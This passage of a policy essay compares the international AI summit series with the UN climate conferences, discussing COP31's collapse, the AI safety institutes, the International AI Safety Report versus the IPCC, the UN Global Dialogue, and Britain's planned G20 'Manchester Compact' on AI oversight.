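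Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU instead. Writing for the Third World Network, which follows the talks from developing countries' point of view, they report that many of those countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. On either account, the consensus rule meant that one bloc could block the text by refusing it. The parties did adopt other decisions, but most were limited or procedural. They failed to agree on their work programme for cutting emissions or on guidance for national targets, and both go to the next session.

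An AI summit could not have collapsed in this way, because its host can publish a text without the countries that refuse to sign. COP31 had a similar side agreement. Around 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge that electricity will supply 35% of final energy use by 2035, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. The failure in Antalya is therefore poor evidence of what AI summits will do, but it is a good reason not to give them a consensus rule.

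The American position is more relevant. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026) and is leaving the UNFCCC itself. It sent no official delegation to COP31 in Antalya. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) describes many American lawmakers and governors there who promised that their country would return "with humility", but they could not commit it to anything. Voluntary targets had made it easier for the United States to join the Paris Agreement, but they did not keep it in. If AI summit hosts soften a text to win an American signature, the commitment will probably last only as long as the government that signed it.

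### Few actors, sharp rivalry and little time

Perlo points out that his analogy is imperfect. Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, whereas a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, control the most advanced AI. In the past decade 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year, and 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion, according to UNEP's summary on Desdemona Despair. An agreement on advanced AI would require changes from far fewer countries and could start with two governments and perhaps a dozen companies.

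Having a small number of actors also makes national law more useful. Many of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, and most want to sell in Europe, so two legislatures can regulate much of the industry without a treaty. But it also makes each actor's participation more important. If one leading developer drops its safety thresholds, the others may achieve little by keeping theirs and may lose customers, whereas the remaining countries can still reduce warming a little if one middle-sized country ignores its climate target.

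Rivalry makes that last problem worse. The dispute over China's exemption from Kyoto was mainly about economic competition, and Perlo accepts that it had none of the national security concerns of the AI race. Governments can check many emissions from fuel use and trade records, and cheap solar power has given them selfish reasons to cut emissions. A government that suspects its rival of secretly training a more powerful model has no similar way to check and no similar incentive to hold back. Hassabis told Axios that countries racing for a technological edge could make choices that harm humanity as a whole. Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous weapons, but those agreements usually depended on inspections, which the AI summits have not come close to negotiating.

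The pace of the technology is the best argument for Perlo's proposal. Countries renew their climate pledges every five years, while AI summits have been held six to twelve months apart, which is frequent for diplomacy but still slow compared with AI development. Companies can revise a safety framework at any time. This lets them respond to a new danger within weeks, but it also lets them relax a threshold before the change can be discussed at the next summit.

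It makes sense to prepare text before a crisis, because negotiators who wait for one will have little time to agree on anything. Detailed limits on particular models would probably be out of date before enough governments ratified them. Rules about who may inspect a developer, what it must report and how quickly should last longer. They would also provide the review that the Seoul commitments lack, and governments could apply them first to the companies that have already signed those commitments.

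## The view that the series leaves lasting institutions

The most favourable view of the AI summits is that a summit can be worth holding even if the discussion strays from its subject and the promises are weak, as long as it leaves behind people who keep working afterwards. A declaration dates quickly as the models improve, but a government team that tests each new model gets better at testing. In *The AI Summit Series*, a GovAI article written before the Paris summit, Velasco noted that observers already saw the AI safety institutes as a result of the series. She wanted the institutes to coordinate their work through later summits, where governments could agree on shared research, common testing methods and perhaps a plan for responding quickly to a new danger.

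### What works between COPs

The climate talks have plenty of this routine administration. The treaty's parties fund the Bonn secretariat according to an agreed scale, so its existence doesn't depend on whichever country is hosting the conference. Industrialised countries report their emissions every year. The Paris Agreement also requires most of its members to report on their progress every two years, and experts from other countries review the reports. Governments need permanent staff to count emissions, and those staff keep working even when a conference fails.

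Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP, set up the IPCC in 1988, four years before governments adopted the climate treaty. Its first assessment, in 1990, helped start the treaty negotiations. The COP relies on the IPCC's reports and sometimes requests one, but the IPCC has its own member governments and budget.

The lack of a treaty is therefore a bigger obstacle to an AI secretariat or compulsory reporting than to a scientific body. The IPCC began without a treaty, although it needed governments to keep funding it. Broad membership also helps a body last. The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave both the IPCC and the UNFCCC, and both have carried on. A body with one main sponsor would have more trouble surviving that sponsor's departure.

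### The AI safety institutes

Most of Britain's AI Safety Institute existed before the Bletchley summit, in the form of a government taskforce. The government announced the taskforce, which focused on advanced models, in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September (transcript in *Large language models*, 2023). At the time of Bletchley, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and the United States announced its own institute. Japan followed in February 2024.

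*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their central work is evaluation, which means giving a model a series of tasks to find out, for example, whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also do research, help to develop standards and bring governments and companies together. The paper reports that critics have raised concerns about the institutes' narrow focus, their overlap with existing standards bodies, and close ties to industry that could affect their impartiality.

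At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members differed in origin and role. The EU's AI Office grew out of legislation that the European Commission had proposed in 2021, and it regulates companies as well as testing models. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre.

The summits deserve more credit for some of these bodies than for others. Britain would probably have kept its taskforce without Bletchley, since it had already funded the taskforce and appointed its chair. The American institute was part of a wider push on AI by the Biden administration, although the timing of the announcement suggests that the summit at least sped it up. The case for crediting the summits is stronger for Japan's institute, because Araujo and colleagues find that the British process heavily influenced all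 three institutes and Japan acted only after Bletchley. The network is the clearest product of the series, because governments agreed to it at a summit.

All of them then had to survive a change in political priorities. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and emphasised crime and national security over bias. That June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would still test models, but the department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

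A new name is weak evidence of decline. The chair of a House of Lords committee had complained of the British body's "continual name changes" even before these, according to a transcript from the UK Parliament. Funding, staff and access to models are better measures, and the British institute has grown on these. Araujo and colleagues listed its funding in 2024 as £100 million until 2030. The AI Security Institute now reports £66 million a year, which would exceed that total in two years. It also reports more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), in December 2025 the institute published its first public overview of two years of testing, which covered areas such as cybersecurity, biology and autonomous behaviour.

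The institute has also outlasted the politicians who created it. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with it and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The latest Budget put a further £500 million into cyber defence, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though only part of that can go to the institute.

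The AI Security Institute still lacks power over the companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that it helps Britain keep in touch with the United States and China, but that its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow. A company that gives the institute access voluntarily can also set terms. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The evaluator may not have been the institute, but any tester without legal powers could face the same problem.

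The prediction of lasting institutions has so far held up in Britain, though the British institute has no treaty behind it, as the climate secretariat does. It survives because successive governments have wanted their own experts on a technology that worries them. A future government could close it far more easily than it could leave a treaty. Less drastically, it could keep the staff and the testing but change their purpose, as the American government did.

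### The safety report and the IPCC

The International AI Safety Report has a clearer origin at Bletchley. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, with support from a group of academics and advice from a panel of representatives of the participating countries. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

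People often call it an IPCC for AI. The label could also fit the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Two UN agencies, 1988 | The British government, 2023 | The UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Authors | Scientists, mainly from lists that governments and observer organisations submit | Bengio and a group of independent experts | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
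| Role of governments in the text | They approve the main summary line by line | Their representatives advise; the chair and writers decide | They appoint the members, who write independently |
| Frequency | A full assessment every five to seven years | Roughly once a year, with shorter updates in between | Once a year |
| United States | Announced its departure in January 2026 | Did not back the 2026 edition | Voted against appointing the members |

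The row on the text shows the most important difference. Governments approve an IPCC summary line by line, which is slow and lets a reluctant government haggle over a sentence. But once they have approved it, none of them can easily disown the science. Bengio's group can publish much faster, which matters more when the subject changes every few months, and no government can water down a finding. However, a government can ignore the result without contradicting anything it has agreed to.

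The United States declined to back the report in 2026. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) cites this as a sign that political appetite for cooperation on AI is waning. The report still came out, whereas under the IPCC's procedure American objections could have delayed the summary or changed its wording. The lack of American endorsement is still a real loss, because so many AI models are American.

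Chatham House also makes the best case for continuing such reports. It argues that scientist-led work has "a strong depoliticizing effect", so that researchers in rival countries can trust findings even when their governments do not trust each other. The safety report's own future is less certain. It has depended on one sponsor and one well-known chair, and the UN panel now covers some of the same ground with a permanent mandate. Governments that want to save money may ask why they need both. The safety report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel has a much wider brief, but the same argument for a narrow focus was made for the safety summits before their agenda widened.

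### A forum kept ready for a crisis

Some people defend holding the summits even when they achieve little. An international governance expert, whom Transformer did not name, said before the New Delhi summit that the key thing was for the series to continue. He asked readers to imagine that it had ended and that "something bad happens in the world" in 2029 or so. Everybody would then agree on the need to meet, he said, and would be grateful to have a summit series already. On this view, the summits are a form of insurance, so a year with few results is not an objection to them.

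Chatham House, writing in the same month, accepted that an imperfect summit is better than none but doubted that solutions would "come from a crowded conference room". It expected them to come from smaller expert or regional gatherings, where people could test an idea and win support for it before taking it to a large summit. Its examples included work on technical standards and attempts by civil society groups to agree on "red lines" for risks such as bioterrorism. It also warned that small groups could reproduce the power inequalities of large ones.

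The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since both expect that a crisis may come before any serious agreement. Chatham House wants people to use the time before the crisis to prepare strategies for it. A small group can write these strategies, but someone then has to present them to heads of government.

The weakness of the insurance argument is that nobody has the authority to call an emergency AI summit. The next host could offer to hold one, but its planned summit might be a year away, with half the staff still to be appointed. Even the climate treaty, which lets any party request an extraordinary session, requires a third of the parties to support the request within six months. In a fast-moving crisis, leaders would more likely telephone each other or meet through the G7 or the G20. The AI summits could add a group of officials, company executives and safety researchers who already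 know one another, and the institutes' network may preserve those relationships better than an exhibition does.

Leicht, in *What AI Summits Are For*, is more sceptical about international governance through the summits. He thinks that the United States and China will govern the technology themselves and resist outside attempts to shape it. He sees the summits as useful mainly to "middle powers", countries that have economic or strategic weight but no advanced AI of their own. These countries can use the summits to learn what is coming, work out national strategies and strike narrow deals. If he is right, the series is worth keeping, but there is little reason to expect institutions from it.

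### Two proposals for repair

Velasco and colleagues propose a separate track for advanced AI to protect the subject from the changing interests of hosts. A committee of core countries would set that track's agenda and keep a multi-year roadmap, while the host would set the agenda only for the wider track. Leading AI companies would take part in the core track, possibly as observers. The core countries would also choose each host two years ahead, and technical and ministerial meetings between summits would check progress on earlier promises.

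This would address several faults of the existing series. For example, a standing committee could have asked in Paris what had happened to the Seoul commitments. The core team that stays in place between summits would take on more staff and duties only as the series grew.

But the memo leaves hosts with "final authority over their summit's deliverables". A host that wanted to play down safety could let the committee meet and then leave its work out of the final text. The proposal also depends on both the United States and China wanting to join the committee. If either stayed away, the core track would be a discussion among countries that mostly buy advanced AI from elsewhere.

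Campos and Touzet supported the two-track idea in their commentary for RUSI and suggested another model in case it failed. In 1955, during the Cold War, scientists and officials from both blocs met in Geneva to share technical knowledge about civilian nuclear energy. Campos and Touzet argue that starting with benefits drew attention to safety and helped create a lasting forum on nuclear governance. An equivalent for AI would bring together governments' technical staff instead of ministers and start with subjects where rivals have reason to cooperate.

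The Geneva conference is an imperfect precedent. Governments had begun negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, before the conference took place, so the conference was not solely responsible for the agency. Nuclear knowledge also belonged largely to governments, which could decide what to release, whereas companies hold much of the equivalent knowledge about AI and guard it from competitors. Methods for testing whether a model is dangerous are much easier to share safely than methods for making it more capable, though the two can overlap.

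### COP-like forums outside the series

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance now has features that the AI summits lack, such as open membership and regular UN meetings. It began in September 2025 and held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026. The session drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). All UN members can take part on formally equal terms, and a scientific panel supplies evidence, much as the IPCC does for the COPs. The next session will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

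The Dialogue is still a long way from a COP. It has no underlying treaty, and its first session ended with a non-binding 18-page summary by its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the next chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas. It acknowledges that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder, as it does in the climate talks. Child protection, one of the recurring themes, is probably an easier place to start than the control of advanced models.

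The Dialogue came out of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, and not out of the AI summits, which the Center on International Cooperation lists as a separate process. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General Guterres went further and called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

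The Geneva summit of 21 and 22 June 2027 continues the Bletchley series. It is a Swiss event, though it could look like a UN one because of its location and because the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates at the UN Dialogue. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names federal departments as the organisers, led by Rösti's, and lists international organisations only among the participants. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to direct the preparations, and expects to spend nearly 6 million francs.

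Switzerland has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a source of innovation, wellbeing and social progress, and the conditions for reliable and responsible AI. Safety could fit within the second, but neither is specific to advanced AI. Rösti also wants developing countries to take part fully and thinks international governance should be "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Gianotti's experience running a scientific organisation with many member states may help with the practical work, but it does not give her a mandate to build another such organisation.

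Britain has taken Bletchley's original subject to the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four aims: humans keep control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and the public can trust that AI serves good ends. Leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government will seek common international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

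The institute that Britain launched at Bletchley contributed a lot to the plan. Burnham announced the plan after the institute warned him in a letter that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the letter also described "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. His office's announcement does not mention the AI summit series.

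The G20 has some advantages over Geneva. It includes both the United States and China, whose support is necessary according to *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), and its leaders will meet every year even if interest in AI fades. But it normally works by consensus, so a single large member could weaken the compact, as oil exporters have weakened COP texts. It also has no permanent secretariat, and the presidency passes to another country after Britain's year. Unless the compact gives somebody a continuing job, such as running the inspections or collecting the incident reports, its future will depend on the next host's priorities, as Bletchley's did.
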